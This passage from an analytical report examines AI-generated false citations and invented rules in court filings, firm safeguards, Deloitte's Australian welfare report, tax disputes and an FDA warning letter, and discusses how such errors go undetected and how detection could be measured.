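In all four of the main cases, someone outside the filing party's legal team exposed the errors. Avianca's lawyers did so in *Mata*, and the court did in the other three. Opponents have a strong motive to check citations, and they can do it quickly. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a separate 2026 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the defendants identified invented citations, quotations and legal propositions five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. The plaintiffs' correction removed quotation marks but kept the invented law, repeating the mistake made in *Lacey*.

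Opposing parties and judges can also miss invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a California pet custody dispute in which one side's lawyer drafted the court's order, a common practice. The draft cited two fictional cases, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*. The opponent did not object, the trial judge approved the order, and the problem came up only on appeal.

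Much the same happened in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case. The Supreme Court of Georgia found false citations in both the prosecution's filings and the trial court's order denying a new trial, which the prosecutor had also written. The justices first identified nine bad citations, and the prosecutor then found 12 more, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*. If those 21 were all the errors, the justices caught 43% of them on their first pass, whereas Wilner questioned two of about nine in his first email.

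These figures are not proper detection rates, because both cases became public only because the readers caught something, and a filing in which readers caught nothing would not be counted. Also, neither Wilner nor, as far as is known, the justices set out to check every citation at first. Still, these readers were experienced judges with good databases, and they at first missed most of the errors, even though these were the easiest kind to prove.

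A wrong compliance answer may never meet a reader like this. Nobody opposes the officer who writes "no notice required" in a launch file.

### What Charlotin's database counts

In October 2023, a federal judge in New Mexico wrote that his case appeared to be only the second federal case of this kind, according to Government Technology. The usual source for totals is now a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, which covers courts worldwide and has well over a thousand entries.

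An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve false citations, but other invented content also counts. An opponent's accusation that the court never addresses does not. People representing themselves account for more of the entries than lawyers do, so the total is weaker evidence about professional checking than headlines suggest. Someone without a lawyer may have no legal database and no training in reading citations.

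In spring 2026, Charlotin said new decisions were levelling off at roughly 350 to 400 a quarter, a pace that would add 1,400 to 1,600 entries a year to the database. Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from their dates, since two accurate articles written three months apart could differ by nearly 400.

Other differences come from counting different things. In its story on the New Mexico case, Reuters reported that "dozens of lawyers" have been sanctioned, while the database contains more than a thousand decisions. Both can be true because the database includes decisions about people without lawyers, decisions by courts outside the United States, and decisions that criticised someone without punishing them. It also counts decisions rather than errors, so a brief with one invented case can add as much to the total as the 21 bad citations in *Payne*.

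The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI, because most people who use it to write one do not say so. Suppose courts identify 400 bad filings in a quarter. That would be 1% of the filings prepared with AI if there were 40,000 of them, but 0.01% if there were 4 million. Even a reliable percentage would combine how often AI makes mistakes, how often the writer fails to correct them, and how often a court notices.

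The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A judge can confirm in minutes that a case does not exist. Showing that a brief misreads a real case takes longer, and the mistake may look like poor legal work unrelated to AI. If an AI tool leaves out an exception and the lawyer never learns of it, the judge will probably see only a weak argument. Errors of omission, which are especially dangerous in compliance work, are therefore almost never identified as AI errors in court decisions.

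The database can include only cases that reach a court and lead to a written decision. It misses bad briefs that lawyers quietly withdraw, contracts drafted under superseded rules, and tax or compliance advice that no one litigates. The number of decisions is good evidence that the problem is common enough to trouble courts in many places, but it cannot be used to estimate how often compliance staff accept wrong answers.

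### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

According to Steptoe, Castel treated the worldwide publicity about *Mata* as a reason not to impose a harsher penalty. Invented citations became far more common after 2023, which suggests that publicity was not enough to deter other lawyers. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Supreme Court issues its first orders related to AI* reports that the state's appellate courts have noticed an increase in filings with such errors.

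Some lawyers have repeated the offence after a fine. In April 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned Raja Rajan for using AI to create court documents without checking the citations. Rajan had already paid a $2,500 penalty for the same thing, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026).

Penalties also vary a great deal, as these examples show. They are a handful of prominent orders and not a representative sample.

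| Case | Date of order | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | June 2023 | $5,000 from two lawyers and their firm |
| *Lacey* | May 2025 | $31,100 from two firms, briefs struck |
| Oregon winery dispute | Costs order reported March 2026 | Case dismissed, $15,500 fine, $94,704 in costs and fees |
| Pennsylvania repeat offence | April 2026 | $5,000 and classes on AI and ethics |
| New Mexico murder appeal | September 2026 | $5,000, contempt, referral for discipline, temporary bar from appearing before the court |

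Some judges think fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from 2025, the judge disqualified the lawyers responsible. But even a small fine should be enough to make a lawyer check her citations if she knows how likely she is to be caught. Suppose checking 11 citations takes an hour and costs $400 of her time. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check saves money only if her chance of being caught with a false citation is below 8%. At the error rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a document with 11 citations has a 53% chance of containing at least one false citation. Even if readers noticed the problem in only a fifth of those documents, her chance of being caught would be about 11%, so skipping the check would lose her money on average, even without counting the damage to her reputation.

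Raising the fine does little to deter a lawyer who believes the risk of fabrication is close to zero. Schwartz said he had no idea ChatGPT could invent cases. Three years later, Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could make up facts, though one of the justices pointed out that the problem was in the news "every single day". Both men had an interest in claiming ignorance, but their conduct is consistent with it, since a lawyer who expected invented witnesses is unlikely to have sent their testimony to a state supreme court.

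This explanation fits Copeland less well, because he knew about the risk and was busy with another trial. Larger fines might influence someone like him, or at least lead his firm to give one person clear responsibility for checking. They would have less effect on Vahedy, who did not know there was any AI output to check.

The levelling off in 2026 could mean sanctions have begun to work. If the use of AI in court filings kept growing while the number of decisions about fake citations stayed flat, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings must have led to such a decision. But the same would happen if AI tools or citation-checking software improved, or if judges stopped writing a decision about every fake case. The timing doesn't favour any one of these explanations.

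The evidence is slightly better that the cases have changed how lawyers behave after they are caught. Schwartz and LoDuca did not admit the problem for ten weeks. In *Lacey*, the lawyers gave a full account within three days of Wilner's demand for one, and the Georgia prosecutor reported 12 errors that the justices had not listed. Castel's and Wilner's leniency toward candour gives lawyers a reason to disclose their errors. Aarons is a counterexample, since the court found that he showed neither remorse nor concern for his client.

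Because court filings are mostly public, researchers could directly test whether harsher penalties deter lawyers from citing invented cases. They could draw a random sample of briefs from before and after a court raised its penalties, look up every citation, and do the same for a similar court that made no change. They could then estimate what share of briefs cite invented cases and how many of those cases nobody has noticed.

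## Lawyers and firms that had safeguards and still filed false citations

To keep false citations out of court filings, law firms write AI policies, train their lawyers, have a second person review the work and buy tools built for legal research. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, lawyers had at least one of these safeguards and still filed false legal material. They were litigators and insolvency lawyers rather than compliance staff, but compliance departments rely on much the same safeguards.

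### A written rule that nobody followed

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* in June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers in a dispute over legal fees because both sides had cited invented cases in their filings. Only one of the two lead lawyers worked under a rule meant to prevent this.

Kathryn Williams, a partner at a Texas firm, represented the city. Her firm had recently acquired an AI research tool, and its standard procedures required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently. She cited four invented cases in two documents without checking any of them. Her opponent, Kathleen Wilson, practised alone and had no AI policy. Wilson cited two invented cases in a brief drafted with a program called First Drafts.

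Most of the professional courses the Texas partner attended in 2025 covered AI. She told the judge, Sharion Aycock, that the tool was built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern about this, the partner said the tool was supposed to cover the whole region. Aycock found that the partner had known about the limit and had acted in bad faith.

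Wilson said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. She certainly knew about the risk after the January 2026 hearing, where she apologised. Two months later she filed two more unchecked AI documents, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, and they contained nonexistent cases and statutes. Her conduct is evidence against the theory that lawyers fail to check AI output because nobody has told them it can contain fabrications.

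The Texas firm's rule was weak because it relied on the person using the tool to check the output. The order mentions nobody at the firm whose job was to confirm that she had done so.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a much larger firm, had a more elaborate system, which it described in a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026). Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked whether they had. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program. The firm also had a separate process for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI.

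On 9 April 2026, the firm nevertheless filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy. The citation review then missed the AI errors and others that seemed to be at least partly human. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out the problem a week later.

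The motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. In one correction, the firm deleted a claim that section 1519(b) allows relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side.

The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 paragraphs in five other filings. The firm believes that AI caused none of the errors in those other filings, most of which were small, such as a wrong page or paragraph number. If that is right, the firm's review also missed ordinary mistakes, so it was a weak safeguard even without AI errors. The firm does not explain in the letter who used AI, or whether the reviewers misread the cases or never opened them.

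### A warning that the user ignored

The case closest to compliance work is the English case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to colleagues because he was changing firms. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. Judge Mullen asked what power a court had to release a liquidator from liability, which is the kind of question compliance staff ask about what a rule permits.

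A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool produced wording for rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules that expressly allowed a release. The real rule is about who may apply when one of the people being replaced is an administrator and has nothing to do with release.

When Lawyer A first asked for the exact text, on 20 March 2026, the tool's reply included advice to check it on the government's legislation website. Four more replies, between 2.27pm and 2.42pm on 30 March, included the same advice. According to one, the check would take only a few minutes, and a court would look up the wording itself. Lawyer A sent the letter to the court at 2.51pm, apparently without checking. The only precaution was to remove the quotation marks around the invented text, which still followed the words "which provides as follows".

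These warnings were much better than the general disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window because they included the rule, the reason its wording mattered and the place to check it. Lawyer A responded to the doubt by asking the tool again. That can feel like checking, but a second answer from the same model is not independent evidence.

The tool also undermined its own warnings to verify the false text by continuing to supply it and, in one reply, wrongly attributing the quotation to Lawyer A's own message. Both the technology and the firm's governance failed, because the tool invented a rule and nobody at the firm looked it up. Goodman, however, writing in the Law Gazette in June 2026, calls the episode "a failure of governance, not technology".

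Mullen did look it up, because he was surprised to learn of a power he had never noticed. When he asked for an explanation, Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the tool. The tool replied that the quoted wording did not exist and recommended admitting this frankly. Lawyer A instead used it to draft a second letter describing the invented text as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions.

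By the time of the second letter, Lawyer A had a mistake to defend, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, so the letter is weak evidence that Lawyer A trusted the software. Mullen wrote that the chats might be read as an attempt to create a cover story, but he thought carelessness was also possible. He had no statement from Lawyer A and left the question to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates English solicitors. He said he might have done no more than make sure the firm covered its clients' costs if it had given the true reason and apologised at once.

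### Reviewers who assumed someone else had checked

Two experienced solicitors approved the first Pinsent Masons letter. Steven Cottee, a partner with more than 25 years' experience, took the quoted rule at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Their reviews nominally met the firm's requirement that a suitably qualified person check AI-assisted work, although neither solicitor opened the rule.

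Poulton also had a reason for doubt, because she had once searched the insolvency legislation for an express power to release liquidators and had not found one. When Lawyer A produced one, she assumed that her colleague had found something she had missed. She was deferring to a colleague, since neither she nor Cottee knew that AI was involved, but this still looks very like automation bias because she set aside evidence against the AI's answer.

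Butler Snow, a large American firm, also filed false citations despite having safeguards, according to *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025). In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions, the firm emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look well researched and be wholly wrong. Anyone using AI for research needed written permission from their practice group leader and had to check the results fully by traditional methods. A second policy, from January 2025, required lawyers to verify everything that CoCounsel produced.

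Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew about the policy and broke it. In May 2025 he was revising two motions that a colleague, William Cranford, had drafted for him, and he added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Five were false. Cranford proofread the additions and filed the motions. He told the judge that he didn't normally check citations that his supervisors had added.

William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it. Reeves needed Lunsford's written permission to use ChatGPT for research, but Lunsford had never received a request from anyone. The lack of requests was equally consistent with nobody using it for research and with people using it without asking.

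Supervision usually protects against a junior lawyer's mistakes, but at Butler Snow a senior lawyer introduced the error late, when no one expected to check citations anymore. Compliance departments have the same weakness whenever a manager adds a sentence to an analyst's finished memo.

After the false citations came to light, Butler Snow said it would require someone to confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before filing. It also planned to tell junior lawyers that they must verify material even when a senior colleague sends it. The new rule is better than the old one because it applies to every document. Cranford, Lunsford, Poulton and Cottee did not know they were reading AI output, so a rule about checking AI output could not have prompted them to check the citations. The same was true of the local lawyers in *Withers*, one of whom had not read the documents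 to which he let the Texas partner add his signature.

Firms can also require people to disclose their use of AI. Goodman quotes Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, where anyone who passes on work made with AI must say so, confirm that they have checked it and be able to provide the sources. This rule would have alerted Poulton and Cottee if Lawyer A had complied. Asking for the sources is the most useful part, because a reviewer can tell at once whether they are attached.

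### Trust in a specialist product

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a clean record over 40 years, appealed a client's sentence for drug crimes to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool sold with Westlaw. Many lawyers would regard CoCounsel as a safeguard in itself. It produced a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours.

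His brief cited real authorities but attributed three fake quotations to them. It also said that an earlier decision, *Washington*, had reversed a sentence increase like the one his client was challenging, when the court had actually upheld it. Someone who only looked up the case name would have found nothing wrong. The judges became suspicious because the electronic file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

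Howe's six hours show why time spent is a poor measure of review. They look like careful work on a timesheet, and he may well have improved the argument and the prose. But reading and editing a draft does not reveal that a quotation is false. To check the citations, he needed to open two decisions and one note to the sentencing guidelines, which would have taken a small part of that time.

It is less clear that Howe trusted CoCounsel because it was a specialist tool. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with it and had not used it this way for an appeal before. LLRX quotes a 2023 assurance from Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought that year, that CoCounsel "does not make up facts", but nothing in the opinion suggests that Howe had seen it. The judges still wrote that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal supplier, and they cited the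 Stanford study of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

The Texas partner in *Withers* is a clearer example. Her firm avoided what she called open-ended AI and chose software built for its own legal research. That was sensible for a Texas case, but because the software was specialised, using it in Mississippi called for more caution. A compliance team would take the same risk if it asked a tool built for EU financial rules about Singapore's.

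### Whether AI policies are useless

| Case | Safeguards in place | Who found the errors | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Withers* | Rule to verify AI output (one side only) | The court | Lead lawyers fined $3,500 and $2,500 and barred from the court for two years; local lawyers fined $1,000 each and removed from the case |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training, rule to verify, separate citation review | Opposing lawyers | Apology and corrected motion |
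| Pinsent Masons | AI policy, warnings from the tool, two supervisors | The court | Public admonishment; firm referred itself to the regulator and covered its former clients' extra costs |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Permission rule, rule to verify, supervision | Opposing party | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar; firm released |
| *Farris* | Specialist legal tool | The court | Lawyer removed, unpaid for the appeal and reported for possible discipline |

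Such a list can make AI policies seem useless. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*, a commentary on *Johnson v. Dunn*, stresses that the lawyers submitted invented citations "despite firmwide AI policies and warnings". Two of those who broke their firms' rules were partners, who might have been expected to enforce them.

A policy can also shift blame from the firm to the individual lawyer, which gives firms a reason to write one even if it never stops a false citation. The Alabama judge, Anna Manasco, released Butler Snow without sanction largely because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, but she treated the firm's warnings as counting against Reeves. Aycock likewise treated the Texas partner's breach of her firm's rule as evidence of bad faith, and fined her $1,000 more than her opponent, who was under no such rule. The existence of a policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone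 expects it to prevent errors.

Successful checks leave no public trace, because no judge writes an opinion about an invented case that a lawyer deleted before filing. Suppose two firms each file five briefs with invented cases in a year. At one firm, AI put invented cases into 100 drafts and reviewers caught 95. At the other, AI put them into five drafts and reviewers caught none. The first firm has an excellent safeguard and the second has a useless one, but their public records would look the same.

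*Johnson v. Dunn* contains rare evidence about filings that nobody had complained about. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine the federal court filings in Alabama on which any of the five lawyers under scrutiny had appeared since April 2023. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated citations and no real source that was irrelevant to the point it was cited for.

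The audit is good evidence that the false citations were isolated, but it doesn't show that the policy was the reason. All five lawyers swore that, apart from Reeves's two motions, they had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a court. If that's true, there may have been hardly any AI errors for the policy to stop. Or the policy may have worked by keeping the lawyers other than Reeves away from chatbots.

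Comparing law firms with and without AI policies might help show whether the policies reduce false citations. A survey cited by James Bryan Williams, who studied New York's court rules, found that nearly half of law firm respondents had no AI policy. If policies made no difference, both groups should file false citations at similar rates per document prepared with AI. Nobody has published those rates, and a simple comparison could mislead anyway, because firms with policies may also be larger and have better databases and more people to review each document.

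The five cases show that a written policy is not enough. They also suggest which safeguards are weakest. Telling users to check their own work failed at the Texas firm and at Butler Snow, and a very specific warning failed with Lawyer A. A second review is more useful only if the reviewer opens the sources, which Cottee and Poulton did not do. A firm cannot use these cases to estimate how often its own safeguards succeed.

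### What a firm would have to record

Morgan Lewis's audit counted the errors that one group of lawyers had missed, but nobody had recorded how many they caught, so their detection rate can't be calculated. Lunsford told the court that this was the only time in over a decade that he had known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco pointed out that Lunsford had no evident basis for saying this, since he assumed that other people verified citations.

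A firm that wanted both numbers would have to keep five records for each document:

- whether AI contributed to it, including to any text that came from a colleague or another firm
- the AI's output before anyone edited it
- who opened each source, and when
- each error that someone found before the document went out, and what type it was
- for a random sample of finished documents, the result of a fresh check by someone who had not seen the first review

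Suppose reviewers log 18 false citations in a year, and a fresh check of a random tenth of the finished documents finds one more. The best guess is that ten got through and the reviewers caught 18 out of 28, or 64%. Because that estimate rests on a single missed error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 95%. The firm could narrow the range by checking more documents, or by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

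Careful lawyers might have caught the same errors without the policy, so even a precise detection rate would not show whether the policy was responsible. To find out, the firm could introduce a new checking rule in some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and compare the results. It should also count how many correct citations reviewers rejected and how long the checks took.

For a compliance department, the fresh check also has to catch omissions, so someone must research a sample of the questions from scratch. This takes a lot of staff time, but a department that answers 1,000 questions a year could learn a good deal from redoing 50 of them.

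Such records are rare. Williams cites work on AI governance that found systems for auditing and recording incidents were largely absent. But some of the data needed to create these records may already exist. Pinsent Masons could give the court 59 pages of Lawyer A's chats because its AI program had saved them. A firm with similar logs could compare the AI's answers with the finished documents to see which false statements people had removed, without asking lawyers to fill in a form.

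Firms may reasonably worry that an opponent or a regulator will one day demand a record of their mistakes. But Mullen credited Pinsent Masons with being "full and frank" when it produced the transcripts, and the transcripts allowed him to establish, almost to the minute, when the check should have happened. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter contains no comparable account, and a firm that wanted to learn from its failed citation review would need one.

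## AI errors in compliance, tax and consulting work

AI errors are harder to catch in compliance work than in litigation. One reason is that compliance staff rarely have an opponent who would gain from finding the error, whereas a litigator who cites an invented case usually does.

### How compliance work differs from litigation

Many more errors can go uncaught when there is no opponent to look for them. If, for example, an organisation's own reviewers catch 20% of wrong answers and an opponent catches half of the rest, together they catch 60%. Without the opponent, equally careful reviewers catch only 20%. A compliance department therefore needs much better internal review than a law firm to let through the same share of errors.

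Litigators mostly cite judgments and statutes, which they can look up in a legal database, while compliance staff often work from a regulator's guidance or their own company's policies. A general chatbot has probably never seen the payments company's policy on customer balances, so it can only guess at the contents. The compliance officer can catch a wrong guess quickly because she has the policy. Guidance is harder to check because a regulator may edit it on a web page at any time, and an AI answer can quote it correctly while presenting a recommendation as a legal duty. The officer then has to check the guidance's legal force as well as its wording.

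Rules also change, so an answer can be right on the day someone files it and wrong a year later, and no review before filing can catch that. FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, reminds its members to keep up with new and amended rules and to update their written procedures. The officer needs to record the date of each answer and the provisions it depends on, so that a change to any of those provisions prompts a new check.

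Errors can also take years to surface. In a British case that didn't involve AI, a law firm traded from April 2022 until October 2024 without a compliant version of a risk assessment that money-laundering rules required. Solicitor News' *Law firm fined over thirty thousand pounds after serious AML failings exposed* reports that the investigation followed an inspection. Apparently, nobody outside the firm prompted it to correct the mistake for two and a half years.

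An inspection may also miss the error. Suppose a regulator visits every three years and reads a random tenth of the launch files. A file with a wrong answer has a 90% chance of going unread in one visit and an 81% chance of going unread in two. By the second visit, the officer may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model.

Tax work falls somewhere in between. The tax authority may never question a position on a tax return, but if it does, the adviser faces its specialist lawyers.

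### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for people on welfare, such as pauses in their payments. Part of the consultants' job was to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, which is close to compliance work.

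The department let Deloitte analyse the code with a tool built on ChatGPT, but the known errors came from a different use of AI. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist for two "publishing related tasks" shortly before delivery. These were shortening a summary of a court case, *Amato*, and completing and formatting the citations using the team's drafts and its full list of sources.

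Both tasks may have seemed safe because they sound clerical, but a model asked to complete a citation has to supply whatever is missing, and it may make it up. Deloitte did not explain in the letter how this step could produce whole books that didn't exist when the model had the list of real sources.

The errors included most of the types that legal AI tools make:

| What Deloitte cited | What the real record shows |
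|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink | No such book |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" | An article by Carney in the same journal issue, with a different title |
| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act | No such sections |
| A quotation from "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato* | The judge was Justice Davies, and her orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs |
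| A reference number for *Amato* | The number of an unrelated migration case |

#### Who checked the references

Deloitte's own staff were the first to check the AI output, and they corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). According to the letter, everyone on the team had training in the responsible use of AI, including the importance of comparing all output with its sources.

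Both accounts could be true if the team did only part of the review. The difference still affects the remedy, because a firm needs a better process if its staff followed the existing one, and a way to detect skipped steps if they didn't. Deloitte did not say in either letter who opened which sources or how many errors the review caught, so the review's detection rate is unknown.

On 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, an official at DEWR, the client, sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers (DEWR, *Documents Released Under FOI*, 2025). Someone had evidently clicked through the footnotes, but the invented books and articles had no links. The official was checking formatting, not looking for false sources, so this is weak evidence of how well the department could have detected them. It does show that a document can go through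 a visible, fairly tedious check that cannot find its worst errors.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article. BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government* adds that he cross-checked the citations.

A second set of emails, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), shows that on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had raised concerns. Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. The journalist also pointed out that Deloitte had used Carney's article, which it cited under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. The real article criticises strict conditions on welfare, so correcting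 the title would not have fixed the citation.

Deloitte first told the department that the only errors were badly transcribed references. Five days after the first enquiry, the journalist wrote again, this time about the invented quotation from the judge. The lawyers in *Lacey* had made the same mistake by correcting only the two citations the judge had asked about.

Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR disputed this, writing that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused them. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11.

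#### Errors that survived the second check

A table in the department's files lists each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required". In the shorter of the two documents Deloitte delivered, 13 of the 45 entries needed review. Some of the problems were small, such as a wrong publication date.

The table itself seems to contain mistakes. One of Carney's real articles, "The New Digital Future for Welfare", appears with a 2018 date in both documents, but one places it in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The checker marked both citations as accurate, but unless Carney published the article twice, one of the citations is wrong. For another article, the checker corrected the authors' names but did not mention that the title was also wrong.

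These are minor slips, but the conditions for finding them were unusually good. The checker knew that the documents contained invented sources, had a list of every reference, and was looking only for errors. Finding a document with roughly the right name probably felt like enough. A compliance officer who looks up a regulation and finds one with a similar title could easily stop there too.

#### Do false references matter if the findings stand?

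Deloitte delivered corrected versions in late September and said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. According to Accounting Times, the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. This is plausible because much of the review relied on computer code, interviews and internal documents rather than academic articles.

But if the conclusions were the same without the false references, those references had not been supporting them. The replacement references may not support them either. Karp, a political reporter at the Australian Financial Review, found new citation errors in the corrected report, and two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the points it was now cited for. For example, one invented article, attributed to Carolyn Adams, was about lessons from the social security system. The alternative suggested in the department's table, under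 "Deloitte reference", is a real article by Adams about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office.

Replacing a false source with a real one by the same author lets the footnote pass a check that the source exists, but it doesn't improve the argument. A compliance officer who discovers that an AI tool invented a provision should instead ask whether the conclusion is still right, and be ready to change it.

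Canadian Accountant (2026) reports a similar problem in Canada, where a $1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte produced for Newfoundland and Labrador in 2025 cited sources that did not exist. The firm and the government stood by the plan. The provincial body that oversees accounting firms said it would not investigate, for reasons related to Deloitte's corporate structure. A client that hires a large accounting firm for consulting work therefore can't assume that the accounting profession will police the firm's use of AI.

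### Clinco and other tax disputes

The most detailed tax example is the US Tax Court case *Clinco v. Commissioner* (T.C. Memo. 2026-16). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that Peter Clinco, a lawyer who also ran a restaurant, had underreported the restaurant's income for 2015. After he died, his widow continued the dispute. Her lawyer, Abraham Wagner, argued that the IRS's notice demanding more tax was invalid because nobody had signed it in ink.

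Wagner cited four cases for this. Judge Mark Holmes concluded that three of them did not exist as cited and were probably AI inventions. The page Wagner gave for *Cacchillo v. Commissioner*, for instance, falls in the middle of a decision on a different subject. According to Wagner, *Cacchillo* had overturned the other two cases, so the brief contained an invented history of a legal rule.

The IRS's lawyers found the doubtful citations and listed them in their answering brief. Wagner did not explain them in his reply and included *Cacchillo* again in its table of authorities. Holmes wrote that it was "not absolutely clear" whether Wagner had used AI. He imposed no penalty beyond "a bit of embarrassment" and warned that other courts had become stricter.

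#### What the brief left out

The invented cases drew the attention, but Wagner's argument would have failed even without them. Courts had held since before the Second World War that a notice of this kind is valid without a signature. One of those decisions came from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that would normally hear any appeal in the case. Wagner could have discovered that three of his citations were false by looking them up, but he had to research the legal question itself to learn that the law was against him.

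If an AI tool did write this part of the brief, it made both an error of commission and an error of omission. The first hid the second, because a reader who sees three cases that appear to state a rule has little reason to search for the opposite rule. For a compliance reviewer, an invented source is therefore a reason to research the whole question again, not only to correct the citation.

Wagner also relied on the Internal Revenue Manual, which the IRS writes for its own employees. The manual is real, but Holmes noted that it does not have the force of law and gives taxpayers no enforceable rights. A reviewer could therefore find the manual's instructions about signatures and still be wrong about the legal consequences if an employee ignores them.

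Holmes decided the case more than ten years after the end of the tax year in dispute. An adviser who uses AI to prepare a return today may likewise have to defend it in the late 2030s, under the law as it stood when the income arose. The German study of amended laws found that ChatGPT with web search answered fewer than half of the questions about past law correctly.

#### Who finds the errors in tax cases

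*Clinco* was the US Tax Court's first opinion on possible AI hallucinations, but Judge Holmes mentions earlier orders, although Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes *Clinco* as apparently the first Tax Court case to address the subject. In one of those orders, *Thomas v. CIR* (2024), the court found while preparing for trial that cases in a taxpayer's memorandum did not exist as cited. California's Office of Tax Appeals issued its first opinion on fictitious citations in July 2026, according to California Courts' *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026).

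Tax authorities make these errors too. Miller & Chevalier's *Katherine Jordan Quoted on AI Misuse in U.S. Tax Court* refers to an IRS motion that cited nonexistent cases generated by AI. The IRS lawyer took responsibility for the error.

In India, a tax officer appears to have relied on invented law in assessing a company's tax. The officer raised KMG Wires' taxable income for one year from 3.09 crore rupees to 27.91 crore (a crore is ten million), mostly by adding up loans from directors. To justify including the opening balances of those loans, the officer cited three rulings that did not exist. The company's lawyer pointed this out and argued that real rulings held the opposite. The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment in October 2025, in an order reproduced in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025).

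The judges warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results, but they only inferred that AI was involved. The officer had also written that a supplier never replied to an enquiry, although its reply, with about 100 pages of documents, was already on file. This looks more like general carelessness than deference to software.

The Indian case most resembles everyday compliance work, because an official, rather than a court, was applying rules to a company's accounts. The error came to light because the decision cost the company a great deal of money. If the official had wrongly let the company pay too little, it would have had no reason to look up the rulings. Compliance answers often err in the company's favor, because businesses want to hear answers like "no notice required."

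Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* cites Holmes as saying that more than three-quarters of the Tax Court's cases involve people without a lawyer. A count of the court's cases with false citations would therefore be weak evidence about tax professionals.

### A drug maker that never learned of a requirement

The clearest enforcement example of a missed rule comes from drug manufacturing. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

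*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April 2026, reports that inspectors found the company had sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to the letter, the company said it did not know about the requirement because the AI agent had "never told" it.

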